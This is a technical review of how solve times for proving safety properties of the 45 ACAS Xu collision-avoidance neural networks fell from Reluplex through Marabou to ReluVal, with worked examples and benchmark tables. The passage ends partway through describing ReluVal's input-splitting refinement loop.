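# How verification times on the ACAS Xu neural networks fell, from Reluplex to GPU branch and bound

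## The networks, the verification question and how a solve time is measured

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in a given region, which testing on sample inputs cannot do. Since 2017 researchers have often measured progress on a family of 45 small networks that imitate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved a first set of properties of these networks, and one proof took their solver about 50 hours. Later programs check many of the same properties in seconds.

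ACAS Xu is the unmanned variant of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu advises the drone (the ownship) whether to turn, which way and how sharply. Its designers computed this advice by dynamic programming and stored it as a table of scores of hundreds of gigabytes. After a 180-fold reduction, the table covered 120 million discrete situations and still filled more than 2 GB. That is too much for certified avionics, as Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. They trained a neural network that approximates the table in 2.4 MB, but it took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. So they divided the table among 45 smaller networks, only one of which has to run in any given situation.

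Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values between 0 and 100 seconds). Researchers number them accordingly, from N1,1 to N5,9. The five inputs are the distance and angle to the intruder, its heading relative to the ownship, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six fully connected hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z), a function known as the ReLU (rectified linear unit). A network therefore has 300 ReLUs and about 13,300 weights and constants, far fewer than a network that classifies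 photographs.

### The question a verifier answers

A property consists of a region of inputs and a requirement on the outputs. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder straight ahead and closing. Its region is a box, meaning that each input has its own lower and upper limits: a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, an angle within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (almost directly towards the ownship), and speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score.

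Given a network f, an input box X and a set U of unsafe outputs, a verifier checks whether any x in X has f(x) in U. For property 3, four linear inequalities define U as the set of outputs in which the "clear of conflict" score is no higher than any of the other four. If a violating input exists, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and the verifier can return that input as a counterexample. If none exists, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds. An instance is one network paired with one property.

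An instance can consist of several smaller problems. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score, so the unsafe set has four pieces, one for each of the other advisories that could violate the property. Property 6 covers intruders on either side but not those ahead, so its input region is two boxes.

Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one, or rules one out, in polynomial time on every network. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Proving that no violation exists is the complementary problem and is coNP-hard. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that this also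 holds for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The repaired proof also shows that the hard part of verification is finding the right combination of active ReLUs (z is positive and passes through) and inactive ones (the output is 0). Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear function. The remaining problem is a linear program, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints and is easy to solve. With 300 neurons there are up to 2^300 combinations, about 10^90, though many of them correspond to no input.

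A verifier is sound if it never declares a violated property proved, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. Giving up completeness can make a verifier very fast, but its times should not be compared with those of a complete verifier, because it may leave instances unsettled. For example, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, ran an incomplete method based on zonotopes, a simple type of geometric shape, on property 3. It took three seconds to run on all 45 networks, but it proved the property for two of them and returned "unknown" for the other 43.

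Guaranteeing soundness also makes verification slower. The Reluplex algorithm is sound and complete in theory, but the program uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and reset their equations when it grew too large, but they acknowledged that this increases confidence in the results without guaranteeing soundness.

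### Ten properties, 165 or 180 instances

Katz and colleagues defined ten properties. For timing purposes the first four matter most, since each of them applies to many networks.

| Property | Networks in 2017 | Input region | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Distant, much slower intruder | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 |
| 2 | 36 | Same as property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest score |
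| 3 | 42 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |
| 4 | 42 | Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship | Same as property 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 1 each | Differs by property | A particular advisory, or one of a set |

The original selection for properties 1 to 4 has 165 instances. Many later researchers ran all four properties on all 45 networks, for 180 instances, so a total for "properties 1 to 4" can cover either set.

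The input regions differ greatly in size. Property 3 covers 300 feet of distance and a narrow range of angles, while Properties 1 and 2 do not restrict either angle. Property 7 requires that network N1,9 never advise a strong turn in essentially its whole input space, and Reluplex ran out of time on it.

The three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of property 3 are N1,7, N1,8 and N1,9. Tran and colleagues included them and found that all three violate the property. Some authors reverse the usual labels and write SAT for a safe network. Tran and colleagues do this in their explanation of the results table, but the table itself follows the usual convention and lists three networks under SAT and 42 under UNSAT. A reader who relied on the explanation would conclude that 42 of the 45 networks are unsafe. Readers can tell which convention a paper uses by checking which label comes with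 a counterexample.

### Unstable neurons and the linear relaxation

From an input box's limits on the five inputs, a verifier can compute a lower and an upper bound on z for every neuron in the first hidden layer, then the second, and so on. A neuron is active throughout the box if both bounds are positive, and inactive throughout if both are negative. In either case it is stable and behaves as a linear function. Only unstable neurons, whose z can take either sign, cause difficulty.

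Take a neuron with z in [−2, 4]. Its true output y = max(0, z) runs flat along zero from z = −2 to z = 0 and then climbs to 4, so its graph has a kink. A linear relaxation replaces the kinked graph by a region with straight edges that contains it. The upper edge is the line through the end points (−2, 0) and (4, 4):

y ≤ (2/3)(z + 2)

The lower bounds are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle of area 4. For general bounds l < 0 < u, the upper line is y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Some verifiers keep only one lower line, because carrying one line above and one below through the layers takes less computation. The lower line y ≥ αz is valid for any α from 0 to 1, but the choice of α changes the area of the region. In the example, the area is 12 for α = 0 and 6 for α = 1.

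The relaxation is sound because it contains every true output, but it also contains values the neuron cannot output. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 4/3. These errors accumulate across layers because loose bounds on one layer make more neurons in the next look unstable.

For example, max(0, z) − max(0, −z) − z equals zero for every z, so it satisfies a property that requires it to stay below 1 for z in [−2, 4]. A verifier that relaxes the two ReLUs separately must allow the first to reach 4/3 at z = 0 while the second stays at 0. Its best upper bound is therefore 4/3, and it can neither prove the property nor produce a counterexample.

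### Splitting the inputs or splitting the neurons

A branch and bound verifier bounds the network's output over the whole input region. If the bound proves the property, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it may test a few concrete inputs for a counterexample, and then it splits the region into parts and repeats the process on each. The property holds once the verifier has proved it for every part. If the verifier finds a single input that violates the property, the instance is SAT.

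Input splitting cuts the input box into smaller boxes. In the example, with z itself as the input, a cut at the midpoint gives the intervals [−2, 1] and [1, 4]. On [1, 4] both ReLUs are stable and the bound on the expression is exactly 0. On [−2, 1] the upper line flattens to (1/3)(z + 2), and the bound falls from 4/3 to 2/3. Both bounds are below 1, so one cut is enough to prove the property, even though a neuron is still unstable on [−2, 1].

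ReLU splitting treats the two cases of an unstable neuron, z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, as separate problems. In this example, that removes the error entirely because both ReLUs are linear in each case. In a real network, a neuron in the fourth layer depends on all five inputs, so the condition z ≥ 0 generally does not describe a smaller box, and the verifier has to add it as an extra constraint, for instance in a linear program. ReLU splitting needs at most 300 nested splits, after which every neuron is fixed and the subproblem is linear. Input splitting has no such limit. It finishes when a property holds with some margin, because the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink, but it could continue forever if the property holds with no margin.

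Input splitting is attractive for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. Halving each input's range once produces 32 boxes, whereas doing the same for a 28-by-28-pixel image, which has 784 inputs, would produce about 10^236. Splitting one of the five ranges also tends to tighten the bounds on neurons throughout the network, while fixing one neuron in a late layer may do little to tighten the bounds on others. For image networks, splitting on neurons is the better choice because each pixel usually has only a small effect.

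Complexity theory gives some support to the idea that having few inputs makes verification easier, though it does not deal with input splitting directly. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a known bound on the number of linear regions, the pieces of input space on which a network is a single linear function. The bound grows as n^(hd), where n is the number of neurons per hidden layer, h the number of hidden layers and d the number of inputs. For ACAS Xu, ignoring constant factors, that is 50^30, or about 10^51, which is far below 10^90 but still far too large to be a practical running time. The paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm does essentially better than enumerating these regions in the worst case. ACAS Xu properties can be proved in seconds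 because these networks and properties are much easier than the worst case.

### What the clock measures

Unless stated otherwise, solve time means the wall-clock time a verifier takes to return SAT or UNSAT on one instance, though published figures often measure something else.

Many of the reported solve times are totals. Katz and colleagues give one total per property and result, from which readers can learn little about a typical instance. When Tran and colleagues reran Reluplex on property 3, the 45 networks took 28,454 seconds in total, with single instances ranging from one second to 6,156. The three networks that violated the property took at most three seconds each, as expected, because a search can stop at the first counterexample it finds, while a proof has to cover the entire region. A set of instances with many violations will therefore favour a program that is good at guessing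 counterexamples.

CPU time adds up the work of all processor cores. If four cores are busy for 100 seconds, the wall-clock time is 100 seconds and the CPU time is 400. Running in parallel can therefore shorten wall-clock time without reducing CPU time. CPU time also excludes work done on a graphics processor, so it would make a verifier that runs mainly on one look faster than it is. Wall-clock time includes that work, but it depends on the machine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition that addresses this by running all tools on rented hardware of equal cost. Participants must fix their settings before the final test sets become public.

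If a run times out at one hour, we know only that its solve time exceeds one hour. Papers treat such runs differently. Some leave them out of the total, which makes a slow tool look faster than it is, and others record the time limit as the solve time. If the older tool timed out and the newer one finished, the calculated speedup (the older tool's time divided by the newer tool's) is only a lower bound.

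## Simplex-based solvers: Reluplex's first times and Marabou's later ones

According to Katz and colleagues, the tools available in 2017 could verify neural networks with about one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Several early researchers had translated networks for general-purpose SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true when its basic statements are, for instance, linear inequalities. A network's weighted sums become linear equations that must all be true at once, which such a solver handles easily. But each ReLU adds an "or" between its inactive and active cases, and a solver that tries the combinations one by one may never finish.

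Reluplex, whose name joins "ReLU" and "simplex", postpones each choice between the two cases and never has to make most of them.

### How Reluplex searches

Simplex is a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex uses only its first phase, which looks for values that satisfy all the constraints without optimising anything. The algorithm keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable, along with a set of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one "basic" variable in terms of the "non-basic" ones. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and of every basic variable that depends on it. A pivot rewrites the equations so that a basic and a non-basic variable swap roles, which lets the algorithm update the formerly basic one. If a basic variable is outside its bounds and no variable in its equation has room to move it back towards them,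 the constraints have no solution.

Reluplex represents each hidden neuron by two variables. The variable b holds the neuron's weighted sum and connects it to the previous layer, while f holds its output and connects it to the next. No linear equation ties f to b, so the pair can temporarily be inconsistent, with f different from max(0, b). The search then runs as follows:

1. Bring every variable within its bounds by ordinary simplex pivots and updates.
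2. Look for a pair in which f differs from max(0, b). If there is none, the current values describe a real computation of the network, and the answer is SAT.
3. Otherwise repair one such pair, either by setting f to max(0, b) or by setting b to f. This may push other variables out of bounds, so return to step 1.
4. When the same pair has needed five repairs, split it into two subproblems, one with b ≤ 0 and one with b ≥ 0.
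5. Answer UNSAT once every subproblem has turned out to have no solution.

Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five by experiment, and the count included pivots made for a repair. Without a limit, repairs could go on forever. A limit of zero would bring back the exhaustive case analysis that Reluplex is meant to avoid.

### A two-neuron example

Katz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a network that has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. Its equations are b₁ = x, b₂ = −x and y = f₁ + f₂, so y equals x whenever x is non-negative. The procedure must determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1.

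For each equation, such as a₂ = x + b₂, the solver adds a variable that measures the equation's error and sets both of that variable's bounds to 0. If an equation doesn't hold, its error variable is out of bounds, which simplex can correct. All variables start at 0.

| Stage | x | b₁ | f₁ | b₂ | f₂ | y | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
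| Raise y, then f₁ to match | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | f₁ is not max(0, b₁) |
| Raise b₁ to equal f₁, then x to match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b₂ is not −x |
| Lower b₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | None |

The second neuron now has b₂ = −0.5 and f₂ = 0, which are consistent, so the solver returns SAT with x = 0.5. It repaired one pair once and never split. The order of the steps matters because the solver found which neuron was active by following the linear constraints, whereas a solver that began with the "or" statements would have had to pick a case for each neuron first.

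### Tighter bounds, undone splits and rounding

Proving that no solution exists is harder, because repairs alone cannot show it. Bound tightening helps Reluplex most here. If an equation gives one variable as a weighted sum of others, Reluplex can compute an upper bound for that variable from the upper bounds of the variables with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. Swapping the upper and lower bounds in this calculation gives the variable's lower bound.

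Suppose the example instead limited x to the interval from 0 to 0.4. Then b₁ and f₁ are at most 0.4. Since b₂ = −x is at most 0, the second neuron is inactive and f₂ is 0. Therefore y is at most 0.4, which contradicts the required minimum of 0.5, so the solver returns UNSAT without splitting.

In a larger network, the bounds rarely fix every neuron as active or inactive at once, but each split tightens some bounds, which may fix more neurons. Katz and colleagues often observed that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening eliminated all the others. Their program tightened bounds on one variable after every pivot and on the whole tableau every few thousand pivots, because doing the whole tableau each time would have required too much computation.

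The solver also uses contradictory bounds to determine how far to backtrack. For instance, after eight nested splits, it may derive a lower bound for a variable that is greater than the variable's upper bound. If the contradiction follows from the fifth split alone, the sixth, seventh and eighth are irrelevant, so the solver can undo all three immediately. SAT and SMT solvers have long used this technique, known as conflict analysis.

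A run on a large network can require millions of pivots, and floating-point rounding errors build up over them. Every 5,000 pivots, the program substitutes the current values into the original equations and adds up the discrepancies. If the total exceeds one millionth, it rebuilds the tableau from the original one with a shorter series of pivots. Most of the experiments needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues listed externally checkable proofs as one possible later step toward better guarantees of soundness.

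### The test against general solvers

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer problems. They arbitrarily picked two ACAS Xu networks and asked eight simple questions, each about whether one output could reach a given constant. The answer to all eight was yes. The time limit was four hours.

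| Solver | Questions answered | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 each |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. Gurobi's logs showed that it answered within a second whenever it didn't need to split cases, faster than Reluplex on the same questions, but timed out whenever it did.

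The ReLU encoding for Gurobi probably contributed to this, because it used a very large constant M instead of each neuron's own bounds. For the neuron from the previous section, with z between −2 and 4, the linear relaxation allows outputs up to 4/3 at z = 0. With bounds of −1,000 and 1,000, it allows outputs up to 500 and is almost useless to the solver. In a later test by Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Gurobi started from bounds that another method had calculated and solved 673 of 990 instances on image networks. So the 2017 test shows that Reluplex beat the general solvers as Katz and colleagues set them up. The test also contains no UNSAT instances, which are the ones that require a proof, and proofs account for most of the long running times on ACAS Xu.

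### The ten properties in 2017

The main experiment covered the ten properties. The nesting column below gives the maximum depth of nested splits, averaged over the networks in each row.

| Property | Result | Networks | Total seconds | Total splits | Nesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UNSAT | 41 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 1 | Timeout | 4 | – | – | – |
| 2 | UNSAT | 1 | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
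| 2 | SAT | 35 | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3 | UNSAT | 42 | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
| 4 | UNSAT | 42 | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5 | UNSAT | 1 | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6 | UNSAT | 1 | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7 | Timeout | 1 | – | – | – |
| 8 | SAT | 1 | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9 | UNSAT | 1 | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10 | UNSAT | 1 | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

The longest time reported for a single network was 180,288 seconds, or 50 hours, on property 6. Property 1 averaged 2.7 hours on the 41 networks that finished, while property 3 averaged 11 minutes and property 4 averaged five. Katz and colleagues name neither the machine nor the time limit for this experiment, so the timeouts on properties 1 and 7 do not provide a usable lower bound. The machine was probably not unusual, because when Tran and colleagues reran property 3 on their own computer, their total was within about 1% of the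 original. Their run included three more networks, but each took only seconds.

The average nesting depth never exceeded 69, far below the 300 neurons, so Reluplex left most of them unsplit. It was slow because each split took a long time. Dividing splits by seconds gives between 1.8 and 4.5 splits per second in every row but one. The exception is the single network that satisfies property 2, with 191 per second, which Katz and colleagues do not explain. After each split, the solver has to pivot, repair and tighten bounds on a large tableau until it reaches a contradiction or splits again. A faster verifier therefore needs fewer splits or much less time per split.

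Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. "Clear of conflict" can therefore receive the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the original lookup table. Simulations had already revealed it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

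Solve times also depend steeply on the size of the input region. On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary input points and checked whether the advisory stays the same when every input moves by at most δ. For the fifth point it always did:

| δ | Seconds to prove |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

Making the region ten times as wide in each direction made the proof about 2,400 times slower. The network is the same in all five rows, so network size alone is a poor predictor of how hard an instance is. The effect of region width also explains why properties 3 and 4, which have narrow regions, were so much faster to check than property 1.

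The shape of the ACAS Xu networks also helped. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018), written by the Reluplex developers and researchers at Intel, reports that networks with many narrow layers are generally easier for the solver than networks with a few wide ones. It adds that dividing ACAS Xu into 45 small networks made each network's properties easier to verify.

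### Marabou on one core and on eight

In 2019 the Reluplex group and its collaborators released a successor, Marabou. It began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex, with its own simplex engine and limited support for reasoning about the network's layers (Wu, Isac and colleagues, *Marabou 2.0*, 2024). The 2019 release could already divide an instance among several processor cores by splitting the input region. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) developed this method in detail under the name Split-and-Conquer and measured its performance on ACAS Xu.

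Split-and-Conquer first cuts an instance into as many pieces as there are cores. Each core runs the Reluplex procedure on one piece with a time budget. If the budget runs out, the algorithm cuts that piece into four, puts the new pieces back in the queue and gives each a budget 1.5 times as large. The instance is SAT as soon as one piece is, and UNSAT once the queue is empty. The algorithm therefore keeps dividing only the hard parts of the input region. Work on a piece that times out is wasted, but on UNSAT instances with at least four initial pieces, fewer than a quarter of the calls can time out. This follows from counting the nodes of a tree in which every timed-out call has four successors.

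For networks with at most ten inputs, Marabou also used symbolic bound tightening on each piece, a method from the verifier ReluVal that tracks how neurons depend on the inputs, and it split a ReLU after a single repair. (Wu and colleagues write that Reluplex originally split after 20 repairs, but Katz and colleagues give the number as five in their own paper.) On ACAS Xu, Marabou had therefore largely abandoned the repeated repairs that set Reluplex apart.

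The experiment tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, using Intel Xeon processors and a one-hour wall-clock limit per instance. The table shows how many instances each configuration solved and the total time it took to solve them.

| Property and result | One core, 8 GB | Eight cores, 64 GB, input splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1, UNSAT | 17 in 32,455 s | 42 in 37,125 s |
| 2, SAT | 34 in 17,210 s | 39 in 4,863 s |
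| 2, UNSAT | 0 | 4 in 5,461 s |
| 3, SAT | 3 in 9 s | 3 in 10 s |
| 3, UNSAT | 42 in 18,254 s | 42 in 4,900 s |
| 4, SAT | 3 in 5 s | 3 in 11 s |
| 4, UNSAT | 42 in 6,689 s | 42 in 1,468 s |

The total time for property 1 is higher on eight cores than on one because the totals exclude timeouts and eight cores solved 25 more instances. Counting each timeout as 3,600 seconds gives about 133,000 seconds for one core and 48,000 for eight.

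Proofs of properties 3 and 4 allow a cleaner comparison, because both configurations completed all 42 of them and Reluplex had proved both properties for the same networks in 2017. Marabou on one core took 18,254 seconds for property 3 and 6,689 for property 4, compared with 28,156 and 12,475 for Reluplex. It was therefore 1.5 and 1.9 times as fast, though part of the improvement may come from a faster machine. Using eight cores instead of one sped Marabou up by further factors of 3.7 and 4.6. If all eight cores were busy throughout, total CPU time roughly doubled. Parallelism may not account for all of this further speedup, because Wu and colleagues list the special settings for small inputs under the parallel configurations and do not say whether the one-core runs used them.

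They also tested three new techniques on the same eight cores:

- **Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs.** The solver picks an early neuron whose lower and upper bounds are nearly symmetric around zero, so that both cases are about equally hard and neither core sits idle.
- **A rule for which case to try first.** It prefers the case with the wider range of values, where a counterexample seems more likely.
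- **Preprocessing.** The solver assumes that a neuron is in one state and spends up to two seconds looking for a contradiction. If it finds one, the neuron must be in the other state.

On ACAS Xu, input splitting solved 175 of the 180 instances and ReLU splitting solved 170. Adding the rule for ordering cases to input splitting solved one more instance, while preprocessing solved no more and increased the total time by about 10%. ReLU splitting did best on networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels, where it solved 203 of 300 instances, compared with 151 for one core without any partition and 97 for input splitting on eight cores.

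Adding cores shortened solve times up to a point. Wu and colleagues ran five of the hardest ACAS Xu proofs that four cores could complete in under two hours on Amazon's cloud, using up to 1,000 workers. Average solve time fell steadily until well over a hundred workers were running, then levelled off at a few minutes.

Neurify proved property 1 much faster than Marabou on the same machines. It also splits the input region, but it relies on bound calculations that take much less computation than simplex. Neurify proved the property for all 45 networks in 558 seconds, while Marabou's best configuration proved it for 43 in about 40,000 seconds. Marabou found more counterexamples to property 2, with 39 against Neurify's 33.

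### A new local search

When Reluplex repairs a pair by setting f to max(0, b), it can violate a linear constraint, and restoring that constraint can make the same pair inconsistent again. The solver may then repeat these steps until the repair limit forces a split. In 2022, Wu, Zeljić and their co-authors replaced the repairs with a procedure that measures the inconsistency of the whole network and tries to reduce it.

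For a ReLU with input b and output f, Wu and colleagues define the error as the smaller of f − b and f. The linear relaxation keeps both from being negative, and the error is zero exactly when f = max(0, b). If b = 1 and f = 2, for example, then f − b = 1, so the error is 1. The sum of these errors over all neurons is called the "sum of infeasibilities". If the solver finds values that satisfy the relaxation and make this sum zero, it has found a genuine counterexample.

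A linear programming solver cannot minimise this sum directly, because "the smaller of" is not a linear function. The procedure, DeepSoI, therefore picks one of the two terms for every neuron, f − b or f, which amounts to assuming that the neuron is active or inactive, respectively. The sum of the chosen terms is linear, so DeepSoI can minimise it. It then switches the term of one randomly chosen neuron and minimises again. It always keeps a switch that lowers the result, and sometimes keeps one that raises it so that the search can escape dead ends. The probability of keeping a switch that raises the result shrinks exponentially with the size of the increase. After two rejected switches, DeepSoI stops and splits on the neuron whose switches have recently changed the sum most.

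Given unlimited time, this random search would find any counterexample that exists, but there is no guarantee of how soon. It is not a practical way to prove that none exists, so proofs still rely on splitting. The search helps with proofs indirectly, through better choices of which neuron to split and through bounds that simplex derives along the way.

Wu and colleagues tested DeepSoI on 990 instances from four families of image networks, using one thread and a CPU limit of one hour. With the same rule for choosing splits, adding DeepSoI raised the number of solved instances from 463 to 711. The gain may be smaller on ACAS Xu, which was not among the four families. ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, solved more instances than DeepSoI when the time limit was below about 30 seconds. Wu and colleagues suggest that DeepSoI spends more time at each step of the search, which may not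 help on easy instances that quick splitting can solve.

### Marabou 2.0

By 2024 little of the original Reluplex procedure remained. Marabou 2.0 uses DeepSoI by default, and every time the search reaches a new state, it works through the entire network layer by layer, computing one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron. It immediately uses these bounds to fix neurons as active or inactive. In 2017 Reluplex derived its bounds from the equations in the tableau, without a separate model of the network's layers.

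Splitting a ReLU in Marabou used to add equations, which forced the solver to recompute its tableau. In version 2.0, a split only changes bounds on existing variables, and Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. A better data structure made one preprocessing step about 60 times faster. When several cores are available, Marabou by default splits on inputs if the network has ten or fewer inputs, and on ReLUs otherwise.

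To measure the combined effect, Wu and colleagues ran an early version of Marabou and version 2.0 on 745 instances from four applications, each with one core, 8 GB of memory and an hour of CPU time. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. The time for one proof about a robot's navigation network fell from 1,037 seconds to 56, but the time to find a counterexample for another network rose from 0.2 seconds to 25.5.

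One of the four sets concerns activation patterns in an ACAS Xu network, but none contains the ten standard properties, so the test results cannot be compared directly with the figures from 2020. Marabou entered the ACAS Xu category of the annual verification competition in 2023 and 2024. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) list the same version of its code, so improvements to the solver cannot explain any difference between its results in those two years.

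### Proofs that another program can check

Marabou can also produce the checkable proofs that Katz and colleagues proposed in 2017. Without such a proof, a user can easily confirm a counterexample but has to trust the solver, including its rounding, when it answers UNSAT.

The method relies on Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that if a set of linear equations and bounds has no solution, the equations can be weighted and added to give a single equation that the bounds rule out. In the two-neuron example with x limited to 0.4, the first neuron is active and the second inactive, which leaves y = f₁, f₁ = b₁ and b₁ = x. Adding these equations, each with weight 1, gives y = x. But y must be at least 0.5 and x at most 0.4, so no solution exists. A checker only has to add the weighted equations and compare the bounds.

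For a full network, the certificate is a tree that follows the solver's splits. Each leaf contains the weights that refute its subproblem, and any bound the solver derived from a ReLU needs its own justification. On ACAS Xu, Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 instances, with more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves, and an SMT solver confirmed the rest.

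Not all of the other 67 instances are failures, because an instance with a counterexample cannot have such a certificate. If the 180 instances are the same as in the 2020 experiment, Neurify's results there suggest that at least 133 are provable, and the certificates cover about 85% of those 133.

Wu and colleagues report "only mild overhead" from generating and checking the proofs but give no percentage. In version 2.0, proof production did not yet work with parallel solving, so a user who wanted a certificate had to run the instance on one core, which reduced speed further. The release had a built-in proof checker, and a formally verified one with exact arithmetic was still under development.

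## Splitting the input space with symbolic bounds: ReluVal and Neurify

ReluVal and its successor Neurify both came from a group at Columbia University in 2018. Neurify proved property 1 far faster than Marabou on the same machines. The two programs calculate bounds on a network's outputs directly from the limits on its inputs, instead of pivoting and repairing a tableau. Where the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into parts and calculate again. Each calculation is a short series of matrix multiplications, so a program can repeat it on a very large number of parts.

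### Why plain intervals overestimate

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduces ReluVal using the example of a small steering network. The network's inputs are the distance to an intruder, x, between 4 and 6, and the angle of approach, y, between 1 and 5. Two hidden neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. The property requires the output to be at most 20.

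Interval arithmetic applies each operation to ranges instead of single numbers. Here 2x + 3y lies between 11 and 27, and x + y lies between 5 and 11. The difference therefore lies between 11 − 11 = 0 and 27 − 5 = 22, which doesn't prove the property. But the difference can't actually reach 22, because the first neuron reaches 27 only at x = 6 and y = 5, while the second falls to 5 only at x = 4 and y = 1. Interval arithmetic has this flaw, called the dependency problem, because it treats the two neurons as independent although they share their inputs.

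One remedy is to cut an input's range in half and calculate the bounds for each half separately, since narrower ranges allow fewer impossible combinations. The other is to keep the formulas and simplify them before putting in any numbers. For example, (2x + 3y) − (x + y) simplifies to x + 2y, which lies between 6 and 16.

| Method | Calculated output range | Proves the property? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 0 to 22 | No |
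| Plain intervals, x cut at 5 | 1 to 21 | No |
| Plain intervals, y cut at 3 | 2 to 20 | Yes |
| Symbolic bounds, no cut | 6 to 16 (exact) | Yes |

A single cut is enough if the program cuts y, but not if it cuts x. ReluVal combines both remedies, so it needs a rule for choosing which input to cut.

### How ReluVal carries formulas through a network

Both hidden neurons in the example are always active, so their ReLUs change nothing. In a real network some neurons are unstable, and no single linear formula describes their output. ReluVal therefore stores two linear expressions of the network's inputs for every neuron, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. On ACAS Xu each expression has five coefficients and a constant, which makes 12 numbers per neuron.

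In the first layer, both expressions equal the exact weighted sum. In later layers, a neuron's upper expression combines the previous layer's upper expressions where the weight is positive and its lower expressions where the weight is negative. The lower expression does the reverse. To find an expression's maximum over a box of inputs, the program sets each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit otherwise.

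The ReLU comes next. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, a survey that reimplements both programs, set out the rule:

- If the lower expression is never negative in the box, the neuron is active and both expressions pass through unchanged.
- If the upper expression is never positive, the neuron is inactive and both expressions become 0.
- Otherwise the neuron is unstable. The lower expression becomes 0. The upper one survives only if it is non-negative everywhere in the box, and if not, its maximum value replaces it.

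For the neuron from the first section, with z between −2 and 4, ReluVal replaces the formula that tied the neuron to the inputs with the constant bounds 0 and 4. This loosens the bound on max(0, z) − max(0, −z) − z, the expression from the same example that has to stay below 1. ReluVal's upper bounds on its three terms are 4, 0 and 2, which add up to 6. The triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 4/3.

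### The refinement loop

ReluVal makes up for these losses by cutting the input box:

1. Take a box and propagate the symbolic bounds to the outputs.
2. If the bounds prove the property on this box, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the box's midpoint. If the output violates the property, the answer is SAT.
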